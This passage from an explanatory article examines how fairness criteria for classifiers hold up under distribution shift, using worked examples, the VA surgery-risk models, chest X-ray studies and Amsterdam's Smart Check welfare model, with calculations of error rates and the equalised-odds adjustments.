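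As the researchers acknowledge, the correction made little difference to the selection gap, because a decision maker can equalise selection rates by counting selections in the new data. The correction is mainly useful for estimating how many mistakes the rule will make.

The equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 after the base rates changed, but rose to about 0.15 when the new cutoffs enforced demographic parity. A developer who restores one criterion after a shift can therefore invalidate a certificate for another criterion that the shift had not affected.

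The method also cannot show whether equalised odds still holds, because it takes F and T from the old data and assumes they are still correct. An auditor can use it to forecast selection rates and PPVs, but their accuracy depends on that assumption.

### When the mix of features changes instead

Suppose a score has two levels, and the rule accepts high scorers. In one group, 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers have a positive outcome. At first half the group scores high. Later only a fifth does, but both percentages stay the same. For 1,000 people, the numbers are as follows.

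| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, positive | 400 | 160 |
| High scorers, negative | 100 | 40 |
| Low scorers, positive | 100 | 160 |
| Low scorers, negative | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |

In this covariate shift, the mix of features in the group changes, while the chance of a positive outcome for given features stays the same. The true positive rate falls because half of the positives are now low scorers, up from a fifth. If a second group stays at F = 0.20 and T = 0.80, the two groups no longer satisfy equalised odds, because their true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points and their false positive rates by 14.

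Unlike in groups A and B, PPV stays at 80 per cent here because everyone above the cutoff has the same score. With more score levels, the mix of scores above the cutoff could change, which would change PPV.

In this example, the label-free estimator gives a base rate of zero, when the true figure is 32 per cent. The new selection rate is 20 per cent, so the formula gives (0.20 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0. If the lender corrected people's probabilities with this estimate, it would conclude that nobody in the group would repay.

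A change in base rates cannot satisfy both group-wise prior shift and covariate shift unless the features predict the outcome perfectly. Under group-wise prior shift, the odds of a positive outcome given the features change by the same factor as the base-rate odds, whereas covariate shift requires those conditional odds to stay the same. An auditor who knows only that the base rate has changed therefore cannot infer that F and T are unchanged.

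Randomisation can also make the matched true positive rates differ slightly when the model deteriorates equally in both groups. For group A, the lender accepts everyone the model accepts and a fifth of the rest, so A's final true positive rate is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the model's. If the model's rate falls by ten points in both groups, A's final rate falls by only eight, while B's falls by the full ten because the lender follows the model's decisions for B. A would end up at 0.60 and B at 0.58.

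Doctors have long known of a similar pattern, called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it for diseases defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait, such as diabetes and blood glucose. Tests measure the trait with some error, so they most often misclassify people close to the cutoff. When the whole population becomes healthier, a larger share of the remaining patients are borderline cases, which the test is more likely to miss. A smaller share of healthy people are near the cutoff, so false positives become rarer among healthy people overall.

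In their simulation of this process, lower prevalence reduced sensitivity and raised specificity, as in the two-level example. Each varied by about 30 per cent, and the ratio T/F, which is constant in the PPV formula under group-wise prior shift, varied tenfold. The size of the effect also depends on how the trait is distributed. With two well-separated clusters of healthy and ill people, both rates were higher because fewer people were near the cutoff.

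Their example of a hypothetical family doctor shows how correcting for prevalence alone can go wrong. One study of a test for bacterial infection compares hospital patients with people who are clearly uninfected, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97 per cent. The doctor adjusts for the 10 per cent prevalence among the practice's patients and expects 78 per cent of positive results to be correct. A study in the general population reports a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. With those figures, only 50 per cent of positive results would be correct at the same prevalence.

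Many outcomes in fairness research are defined by cutoffs of this kind, such as an income above $50,000 or a payment at least 90 days late. If a recession lowers everyone's income a little, the people who drop below the line are mostly those who were just above it. Group-wise prior shift describes this change poorly, because these people will still resemble high earners in education and occupation, and the model will give many of them high scores.

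### Bounds for limited shifts

An auditor who cannot predict a shift may still assume it will be small. Chen and colleagues set a limit on how far each group's distribution may move, then ask how unfair the rule could become in any population within that limit.

For group-wise prior shift, the interesting case is demographic parity, since equalised odds does not change. If each group's base rate moves by at most B_g, then with two groups

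increase in selection gap ≤ B_a|T_a − F_a| + B_b|T_b − F_b|.

In the loan example, both base rates moved by ten points, so the bound is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.40, or eight points. The gap grew by the full eight points, from 12 to 20, because the base rates moved in opposite directions. If both had risen by ten points, the gap would not have changed, but the bound would still have been eight points. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people who decide whether to become qualified based on how much they would gain. The bound was accurate when the groups' selection rates moved apart and too high when they moved together.

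Under covariate shift, the bound depends on how much the mix of features changes. Let w be the new frequency of a set of features in a group divided by its old frequency, and let s be the group's old selection rate. Each group can then add at most

√(s(1 − s) × variance of w)

to the selection gap. In the two-level example, w is 0.4 for high scorers and 1.6 for low scorers, which gives a variance of 0.36 in the old population. With s = 0.5, the limit is 0.30, and the group's selection rate did fall by 30 points. The limit is largest when s is 0.5, so a rule that accepts about half of a group has the most room to become unfair.

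Covariate shift can also break equal opportunity, and here the bound is simpler. The auditor finds the lowest and highest true positive rates each group could reach within the allowed shift, then calculates the largest possible gap between groups. If the share of high scorers in each group could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80, so two groups with equal rates today could end up 30 percentage points apart. The hard part is justifying the limits on the shift, because the bound guarantees nothing if the population moves beyond them.

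The classifier may itself cause the shift. In another of Chen and colleagues' models, applicants learn their group's cutoff, and those just below it improve their features enough to pass if they can. The improvement is real, so a person with given features is as likely to succeed as before, and the result is covariate shift. The bound is looser when applicants can change their features more. A lender that publishes separate cutoffs for each group could cause this kind of shift.

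Chen and colleagues also compared their bounds with census data on about 1.6 million people. They trained income classifiers on one US state and applied them to others, or trained them on data from 2014 and applied them to data from 2018. They acknowledge that neither kind of shift was guaranteed to satisfy either assumption. The comparison covered only selection rates for men and women, so it does not show whether the true and false positive rates stayed constant.

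*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) objects that existing methods rely on a particular kind of shift or require advance knowledge of the new population. It proposes training classifiers to remain stable as the population's demographic make-up varies. A change in demographic make-up is different from a change in base rates within each group, although both can happen at once.

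### Testing which shift has occurred

An auditor who has outcomes from the new population can recalculate F and T. Testing for the type of shift can help explain why F and T changed, or help the auditor decide whether to use the old estimates until new outcomes arrive.

In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) provide such tests. They mix old and new records and train a model to tell them apart. The better the model does, the more the data have changed. To test whether the features of positives and negatives have changed, they shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among people with the same outcome and repeat the measurement many times. If the real labels show a bigger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones, the features have changed. To check for group-wise prior shift, an auditor would run this test separately within each group.

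Another test checks whether the chance of each outcome for given features has changed. Polo and colleagues replace the new outcomes with random draws from an estimated model of that chance, then compare the resulting data with the real data. This test is less reliable because it depends on how good the estimated model is. Both tests need some outcomes from the new population.

They applied the tests to monthly records from a Brazilian credit bureau from August 2019 to May 2020, with late payment as the outcome. From the start, they found growing changes in the features, both overall and among people with the same outcome. After February 2020, as the pandemic reached Brazil, changes in the base rate and in the chance of late payment for given features accounted for more of the total change. Neither group-wise prior shift nor covariate shift describes this pattern well. The analysis did not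 divide people into demographic groups, but it is a reason not to take either assumption for granted in lending.

Other evidence supports this. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) used related tests in two medical applications and found cases where the shifts were more complex than researchers often assume. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that in tabular data, the chance of an outcome for given features often changes because the table omits relevant variables. For example, if a local employer closes and the lender's files do not record it, applicants with the same files will become more likely to default.

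One test of whether group-wise prior shift holds needs no new outcomes. If it holds, the new scores in each group must be a mixture, in some proportion, of the scores of the old positives and old negatives. *Quantification under prior probability shift* describes how to find the proportion that fits best and measure the remaining mismatch. Simulated data then show how large a mismatch chance alone would produce. The paper also notes that the scores can fit a mixture even when the assumption is false.

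With the two-level score, any new share of high scorers from 20 to 80 per cent passes the test, because 80 per cent of the old positives and 20 per cent of the old negatives scored high, and any share in that range fits some mixture of the two. The fall to 20 per cent therefore passes, although an estimated base rate of zero would probably make an auditor suspicious. A smaller fall might not raise suspicion. If the share of high scorers drops from 50 to 35 per cent, the estimator gives a believable base rate of 25 per cent, when the true figure is 41 per cent and the true positive rate has fallen from 0.80 to 0.68. A score with more levels would give the test more proportions to check, but in this case only outcomes from the new population could reveal the error.

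## Surgery in veterans' hospitals: eleven years of measured gaps

Checking whether error rates stay stable over time requires true outcomes for each group over many years. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has such records for surgery at its hospitals. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 1,739,666 operations from 2013 to 2023 to follow three models for almost ten years after training.

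The models are random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They estimate a patient's risk of death, unplanned readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and follow the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons use when advising patients. Davis and colleagues trained them on cases from 2013, without race as an input, and measured their performance every quarter from 2014. A false positive is a patient whom a model flags for one of these outcomes but who does not have it.

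Each model used one threshold for all patients: a predicted risk of 3.8 per cent for death, 8.8 per cent for readmission and 3.7 per cent for pneumonia. Because the thresholds did not vary by group, the study tests whether group error rates are stable, not how well the 2016 method works.

The readmission rate fell from 9.3 per cent in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2023. The death rate stayed at about 1 per cent and the pneumonia rate at about 2 per cent, except in 2020, when the pandemic began. Women had lower rates of all three outcomes than men throughout. Black patients had a higher readmission rate than white patients, especially from 2016 to 2020.

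### The starting gaps

The table gives the gaps in the 2013 test data, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Sensitivity is T and specificity is 1 − F, so a positive specificity gap means the first group named has a lower false-positive rate.

| Groups compared | Outcome | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | Death | 5.4 (−5.1 to 15.6) | 2.0 (0.7 to 3.1) |
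| Black minus white | Readmission | 2.0 (−2.4 to 6.1) | −0.8 (−2.2 to 0.6) |
| Black minus white | Pneumonia | 3.4 (−5.2 to 11.4) | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.3) |
| Women minus men | Death | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.8) |
| Women minus men | Readmission | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | 11.4 (9.7 to 13.1) |
| Women minus men | Pneumonia | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) | 9.3 (8.1 to 10.5) |

The specificity gaps by race were small, but all three models failed equalised odds by sex from the start. Women had a much lower false positive rate than men, and the readmission and pneumonia models missed a larger share of women's complications than of men's.

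A shared threshold produces this pattern when one group's scores tend to be lower. The models may have ranked patients about equally well in both sexes. The area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, did not differ detectably between women and men, although the estimates for women were imprecise.

The same pattern is common in medical imaging. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. No model had a significant race difference in the area under the curve at either hospital, but 107 had a significant difference in false positive rate at one hospital and 54 at the other. The group with the fewest false positives often also had the most missed findings. Separate thresholds for each group could in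 principle reduce these gaps, but the researchers did not test them.

### What moved after 2013

Clinical researchers call it fairness drift when a model's performance changes by different amounts in different groups. Davis and colleagues left the original models unchanged for the whole period. In these models, false positive rates rose among both men and women for all three outcomes, but they rose faster among men, so the specificity gap by sex widened in every model.

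The clearest change by race was in the pneumonia model, where false positives rose faster among Black patients. Specificity had started 1.2 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, so the gap must have closed before it widened in the other direction. The readmission model became less accurate overall, but its gaps by race stayed stable.

The widening trends were significant at the 1 per cent level, a threshold the researchers chose because they tested many gaps without a formal correction. The article's text gives the direction of each trend but not its size in percentage points. The tests fitted a straight line to the whole period, so they do not show when a gap began to widen. Accuracy gaps widened alongside the specificity gaps, but this is hardly separate evidence. For example, about 98 per cent of patients did not get pneumonia, so the pneumonia model's accuracy was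 almost equal to its specificity.

Group-wise prior shift cannot explain these changes, because it leaves each group's false positive rate unchanged. The gap by sex also widened for death and pneumonia, whose overall base rates barely changed, so an auditor who monitored only those base rates would have had no warning.

Davis and colleagues did not identify the cause, but it may be a change in the patients' recorded diagnoses. Between 2013 and the following decade, the share with heart failure rose from 9.9 to 12.3 per cent, the share with kidney failure from 11.5 to 14.6 per cent, and the share with complicated high blood pressure from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent. A model trained in 2013 would probably predict higher risk from the extra diagnoses and flag more people. This fits the original readmission model, whose sensitivity rose while its accuracy fell, as if someone had lowered its threshold.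 Under the spectrum effect, we would expect the opposite, because readmissions were becoming rarer.

Covariate shift doesn't obviously fit either. More heart and kidney disease should have increased readmissions, unless other changes outweighed it. Smoking, for example, fell from 39 to 34 per cent of patients. Doctors may also have recorded more diagnoses without patients being sicker, which would change the risk associated with a given medical record.

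The study was much better at detecting changes in false positive rates than in true positive rates. It covered about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and fewer than 40 of those patients died. Even if the model's sensitivity for women stayed at 80 per cent, a quarterly estimate based on 40 deaths could easily be 12 points too high or too low. An estimate of specificity, based on the thousands who survived, would usually be within about one and a half points. The article's text reports no trends in the sensitivity gaps, but with so few deaths, that is weak evidence that the gaps were stable.

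### Recalibrating for the whole population

Hospitals often respond to drift by recalibrating a model, which means correcting its predicted risks to match recent outcomes. Davis and colleagues ran a second version of each model with an automatic monitor. When predictions for the whole population became less reliable, a testing procedure selected either no change or one of three corrections. The simplest correction shifts every patient's predicted risk in the same direction, and the most complex fits a flexible curve.

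| Model | Years of recalibration | Specificity gap by sex, original model | Specificity gap by sex, recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2014, 2018 | Widened | Widened less |
| Readmission | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Widened | Stayed near its starting size |
| Pneumonia | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Widened | Widened about as much |

The article is inconsistent about pneumonia. Its discussion section says recalibration slowed the growth of the accuracy gap between the sexes, but the statistical test showed no effect. Recalibration made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and white patients, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

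These mixed results make sense given how recalibration works. If it lowers everyone's predicted risk without changing the order of patients, and the threshold stays at, say, 8.8 per cent, the effect is the same as raising the threshold. Each group moves along its own ROC curve, so false positives and true positives both fall. How far a group moves depends on how many of its members score near the threshold. In the readmission model, recalibration restored accuracy but left sensitivity below its starting level.

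This matters for a classifier that already meets equalised odds. Suppose a hospital set separate cutoffs for men and women to match their error rates, and an engineer then recalibrated the score for everyone. If more men than women scored just above their cutoff, more men would drop below it. The error rates would stop matching even if the patients had not changed, and the hospital would have to choose new cutoffs.

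Recalibration also tends to suit the largest group, here men, who had 91 per cent of the operations. In the original pneumonia model, predicted risks became less reliable for men but not for women, so the calibration gap between them narrowed. Recalibration helped men more and left a larger gap than doing nothing would have. An auditor who looked only at the gap would prefer the model that was not recalibrated, although its predictions were worse for men. Levelling down can therefore result from leaving a model uncorrected as well as from applying a fairness method.

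Recalibrating each group separately does not reliably reduce the equalised-odds gap. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) found that it reduced the gap in only 19 of 48 runs on synthetic medical data, while group thresholds reduced it in all 48. This is consistent with the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, though synthetic data cannot show how often that conflict would matter in real hospitals.

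### Changes in predictive value

Unlike the error rates, PPV should change when base rates do. In 2013, the readmission model flagged 69 per cent of patients who were later readmitted and 32 per cent of those who were not, which gave a PPV of 18 per cent. If those rates had stayed fixed while readmissions fell to 7.3 per cent, PPV would have fallen to about 14.5 per cent.

The effect on the gap between groups would have been smaller. Women's PPV started 2.5 points below men's, with an interval from 5.4 points below to 0.2 above. If the odds of readmission had fallen by the same proportion in both sexes, the gap would have narrowed to about 2.1 points, a change too small to detect given that uncertainty. A change in only one group's base rate would affect the gap more. With the same error rates in both groups, a base rate one point higher among Black patients than among white patients would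 produce a PPV gap of about 1.7 points. The article's text does not report how the PPV gaps changed, so these predictions can't be checked against it.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes how the PPV of a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center fell when the population changed. In the model's first year, clinicians had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, so PPV fell from about 5 per cent to under 1 per cent. In the original population, the number stayed near its old level, at 22. If the error rates were the same in the broader population, the odds of a true case there must have been about 7.5 times lower. The article does not report the error rates, so some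 of the fall could have come from more false positives.

### From one hospital to another

The population a classifier is used on can also change when another hospital adopts it. Lotfinia and colleagues used the same models and thresholds at both of their hospitals, but the typical race gap in false positive rate was 12 percentage points at the first and 6 at the second. Part of this difference may come from measuring the gap between the highest and lowest group, because the first hospital had four groups and the second had three.

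Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained chest X-ray models at one hospital and tested them elsewhere. One model, which identified X-rays with no sign of disease, had almost equal false positive rates for women and men at the California hospital where it was trained. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A false positive is a sick patient the model classifies as healthy, so the increase could delay treatment for more women.

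The share of X-rays with no sign of disease was 10 per cent in the Californian data and 40 per cent in the Boston data. That difference alone would not change error rates at a fixed threshold. But the researchers say they chose thresholds separately for each dataset, so a different threshold may have caused some of the change. Their tests also found that the images and the base rates within most demographic groups differed between hospitals.

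Yang and colleagues then checked whether fairer models at the original hospital were also fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic trait, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Choosing the model with the smallest original gap worked less well than choosing one whose internal representation of the image revealed little about the patient's age, race or sex.

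VA data provide another example of a mixed shift. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied a Stanford model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery to 397,150 VA patients. The base rate rose from 14.7 to 34.3 per cent, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.74 to 0.70. A change in base rates alone within each group would leave each group's curve unchanged, but in the VA data the area was 0.63 for patients who had taken opioids before and 0.68 for those who had not. The Stanford test had found no such difference, but it included only 8,301 patients and could have missed a small one. Retraining on VA data raised the overall area to 0.82 but did not remove the difference between these two groups. The study did not report gaps in true or false positive rates.

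Schrouff and colleagues showed in more detail how several shifts can occur together. The accuracy of their model for diagnosing skin conditions differed between age groups by about 1 percentage point on US cases and 13 points on Colombian cases. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of conditions and, in at least one subgroup, sent more photographs per case. The researchers tested for shifts and found changes in demographics, in base rates within demographic groups and in the images of people with the same condition.

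Their second application is closer to the 2016 method because it included post-processing for equalised odds, though with a different algorithm. The model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers matched error rates across age groups using patients in general intensive-care units, then applied the corrected model in cardiac units at the same medical centre. The correction reduced the equalised-odds gap almost to zero in the general units but increased it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

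The cardiac patients were older and more often male, and they had different illnesses and treatments. The original model's predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were also less accurate than for others in the general units, but more accurate in the cardiac units. A correction designed to help this age group in the general units could therefore have increased its advantage in the cardiac units.

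## Amsterdam's welfare model: a correction that reversed in use

Amsterdam spent about four years building a model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often than Dutch citizens. The city retrained it and found in new tests that it wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. In 2023 the city tried the model on live applications, where it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreign nationals. The city then gave up the project.

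*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of the systems public agencies use in employment and welfare are still rare. Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, this arrangement is the first of its kind that the journalists know of.

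For Smart Check, a positive outcome is an application that warrants investigation, and a false positive is an application that the model flags although nothing is wrong with it.

### The model and its training data

Before Smart Check, caseworkers read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) cites a city official's figures showing that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

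A flagged application went through three more steps, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and an employee of another department made the decision.

Smart Check gave each application a risk score from 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual features. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

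The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people on welfare. A model trained on such data will give ordinary applicants scores that are far too high. If half of the training cases were positive, 7 per cent of live applications are, and nothing else differs, correcting the odds for the new base rate turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9 per cent. Under these assumptions, the city would have had to raise the cutoff to about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance of a problem.

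The true base rate is uncertain, because the 7 per cent figure is based on flags rather than confirmed problems. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications. In March 2022 it told the city to stop, partly because it thought screening everyone to find so few cases was disproportionate. The city dropped some features the council had objected to, such as age, and carried on.

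### The city's measure of fairness

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot", the city compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. In the notation used for the other cases, this is

share wrongly flagged = (1 − π)F.

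The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It had considered comparing the share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV), but decided that this reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

Its chosen measure also has a practical advantage: unlike F and T, it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags. But a group with a higher base rate has proportionally fewer innocent people, so the model can flag them at a higher rate and still pass. With base rates of 47 and 60 per cent, for instance, an innocent member of the second group could be nearly a third more likely to be flagged than one in the first, and the shares would still be equal.

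The model failed even on this measure, wrongly flagging applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were also biased, but against different people.

| | Caseworkers | Original model, pre-pilot | Reweighted model, before the pilot | Reweighted model, pilot |
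|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship group with more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex with more wrong flags | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

### Reweighting

The city corrected the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the other two combinations.

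Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases are positive. If each positive Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each negative one as about 0.83, the weighted Western group has 50 positives and 50 negatives. Swapping the two weights gives the non-Western group the same totals. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted training data, so the model is less likely to rely on features correlated with nationality.

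Amsterdam reweighted the training data and produced a new model, which applied the same 0.56 cutoff to everyone without knowing their nationality. Reweighting affects the groups' error rates only through what the new model learns, whereas the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues sets them directly. The city was also not trying to equalise F and T. Smart Check therefore can't show how well group thresholds last in use, but it does show how a fairness result measured on one set of applicants can fail on the next.

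The correction worked on the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected for only one trait. Lighthouse found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women. His concern can't be checked using totals for one trait at a time.

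### The pilot

Lighthouse reports that the model screened all incoming applications from June to August 2023, and that a flag could now lead to a real investigation. According to the city's own pages, the pilot started in April. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. This bias was the reverse of the original model's and the same as the caseworkers'.

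Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased and that cases flagged by the model were barely more likely to reveal a real problem than those caseworkers had referred. According to the city's own project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse adds that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no current figures for comparison. If so, both comparisons rely on data about caseworkers' performance in earlier periods.

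In its evaluation, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, had made that certainty a condition for continuing, and in November 2023 he stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000. The council endorsed his decision the following April. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found in its own analysis to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

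### Why the bias may have reversed

Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many people because base rates differed between the training data and real life, and the arithmetic on the 0.56 cutoff supports this. But that difference doesn't explain the reversal well.

If the city had equalised the share wrongly flagged in data where 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were positive, the false positive rate F would have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rates then fell to 6 and 9 per cent while each group's F stayed fixed, the share wrongly flagged would be 27 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. This would be a return of the original bias, but the bias in live use ran the other way. If the base rates were already low when the city measured the groups as equal, further changes at that level would make little difference,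 because 1 − π would stay close to 1. So unless the groups' live base rates were very far apart, their false positive rates must have changed, or at least appeared to.

They could have changed because the applicants did. The training cases came from people already selected for investigation. The negatives among them were people who had looked suspicious and turned out to be fine, whereas most negatives among ordinary applicants never look suspicious. This breaks the assumption behind group-wise prior shift, and it can break it differently in each group if caseworkers suspected some groups more readily. The pre-pilot used ordinary applications, but they dated from the second year of the pandemic, and people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have been in quite different circumstances.

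The labels are another weak point because deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement, as the city admitted. If investigators are too ready to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some wrong flags are recorded as correct, and the model appears to flag that group wrongly less often than it does. This could help explain why the pilot showed the same pattern as the caseworkers. If the investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more easily, those groups would have more recorded wrong flags whether a person or a model had flagged them. The pre-pilot reviewers found the opposite pattern for the original model, but their decisions didn't affect applicants, so they may have applied a different standard.

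Chance may also have contributed to the difference. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them. A 22 per cent difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent, the same relative difference would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Another year of testing would have added several thousand applications, probably enough to tell whether a gap of this size was real.

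The published data can't distinguish between these explanations. Lighthouse has totals for eight demographic splits, for both versions of the model, in the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot. These totals can show that F changed in a group, but not whether the applicants had changed or the investigators had become stricter. To find that out, someone would have to compare the applicants' features between periods and have a second team judge a sample of the same files without knowing the first verdict. The totals also have small faults. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differ slightly from those in its own bias report.

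### What equalised odds would have required

Lighthouse published enough figures on the original model to calculate what the 2016 method would have done with it. Neither Lighthouse nor the city reports the calculations below, which use only the published rates.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
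| False positive rate (F) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The share of a group wrongly flagged is (1 − π)F, so dividing it by F gives the share of negatives. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53 per cent, which makes the base rate 47 per cent. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88 per cent of the group, and dividing that by the base rate gives a true positive rate of 0.444. The same steps give non-Dutch applicants a base rate of 60 per cent and a true positive rate of 0.592. The operating points (F, T) are (0.259, 0.444) for Dutch applicants and (0.439, 0.592) for non-Dutch applicants.

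Lighthouse's methodology does not specify which dataset these figures describe. The high base rates suggest that they come from the training and test data, more than half of which was positive. But the ratio of the two shares wrongly flagged, 17.68 to 13.70, is 1.29, which also matches the 30 per cent difference in the pre-pilot. If the figures come from the pre-pilot, T and F are less reliable, because the experts reinvestigated only the flagged applications.

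Randomising the model's outputs cannot move either group to the other's point, but it can move both to (0.417, 0.563), where the line from the non-Dutch point to "flag nobody" crosses the line from the Dutch point to "flag everyone". To get there, the city would randomly drop 5 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants and flag a random 21 per cent of the Dutch applicants the model had cleared. If the two kinds of error are weighted equally and non-Dutch applicants make up less than about 80 per cent of the total, this rule makes the fewest errors on average of any useful rule that satisfies equalised odds.

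| | Dutch, before | Dutch, after | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.439 | 0.417 |
| True positive rate | 0.444 | 0.563 | 0.592 | 0.563 |
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 48.6% | 53.0% | 50.4% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

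Nearly all of the adjustment falls on Dutch applicants. The rule would wrongly flag 84 more of every 1,000 Dutch applicants than before, but only 9 fewer of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. On the city's measure the bias would reverse, with Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more likely to get a wrong flag. The reversal follows from giving two groups the same F when one of them has more negatives, not from new applicants or inconsistent investigators. Applying the rule would also require each applicant's nationality, which the developers had deliberately kept out of the model, and officials would have to explain to some Dutch applicants that they were under investigation because of a random draw.

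The full risk scores might allow a better meeting point with less randomness, but the published table gives only one point on each group's curve.

A less drastic way to narrow the gaps would be to drop 35 per cent of non-Dutch flags at random and leave Dutch applicants alone. The selection rates would be almost equal, the gap in F would shrink from 18 points to 3, and the gap in T from 15 points to 6. The gap in the share wrongly flagged would also fall, and the gap in wrong flags as a share of flags would stay the same. This example shows that several fairness measures can improve at once, which the impossibility theorems do not rule out. Lighthouse therefore overstates the conflict between measures when it compares it to whack-a-mole, with any improvement on one measure making another worse. However, the model would miss 62 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that warranted investigation,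 up from 41 per cent.

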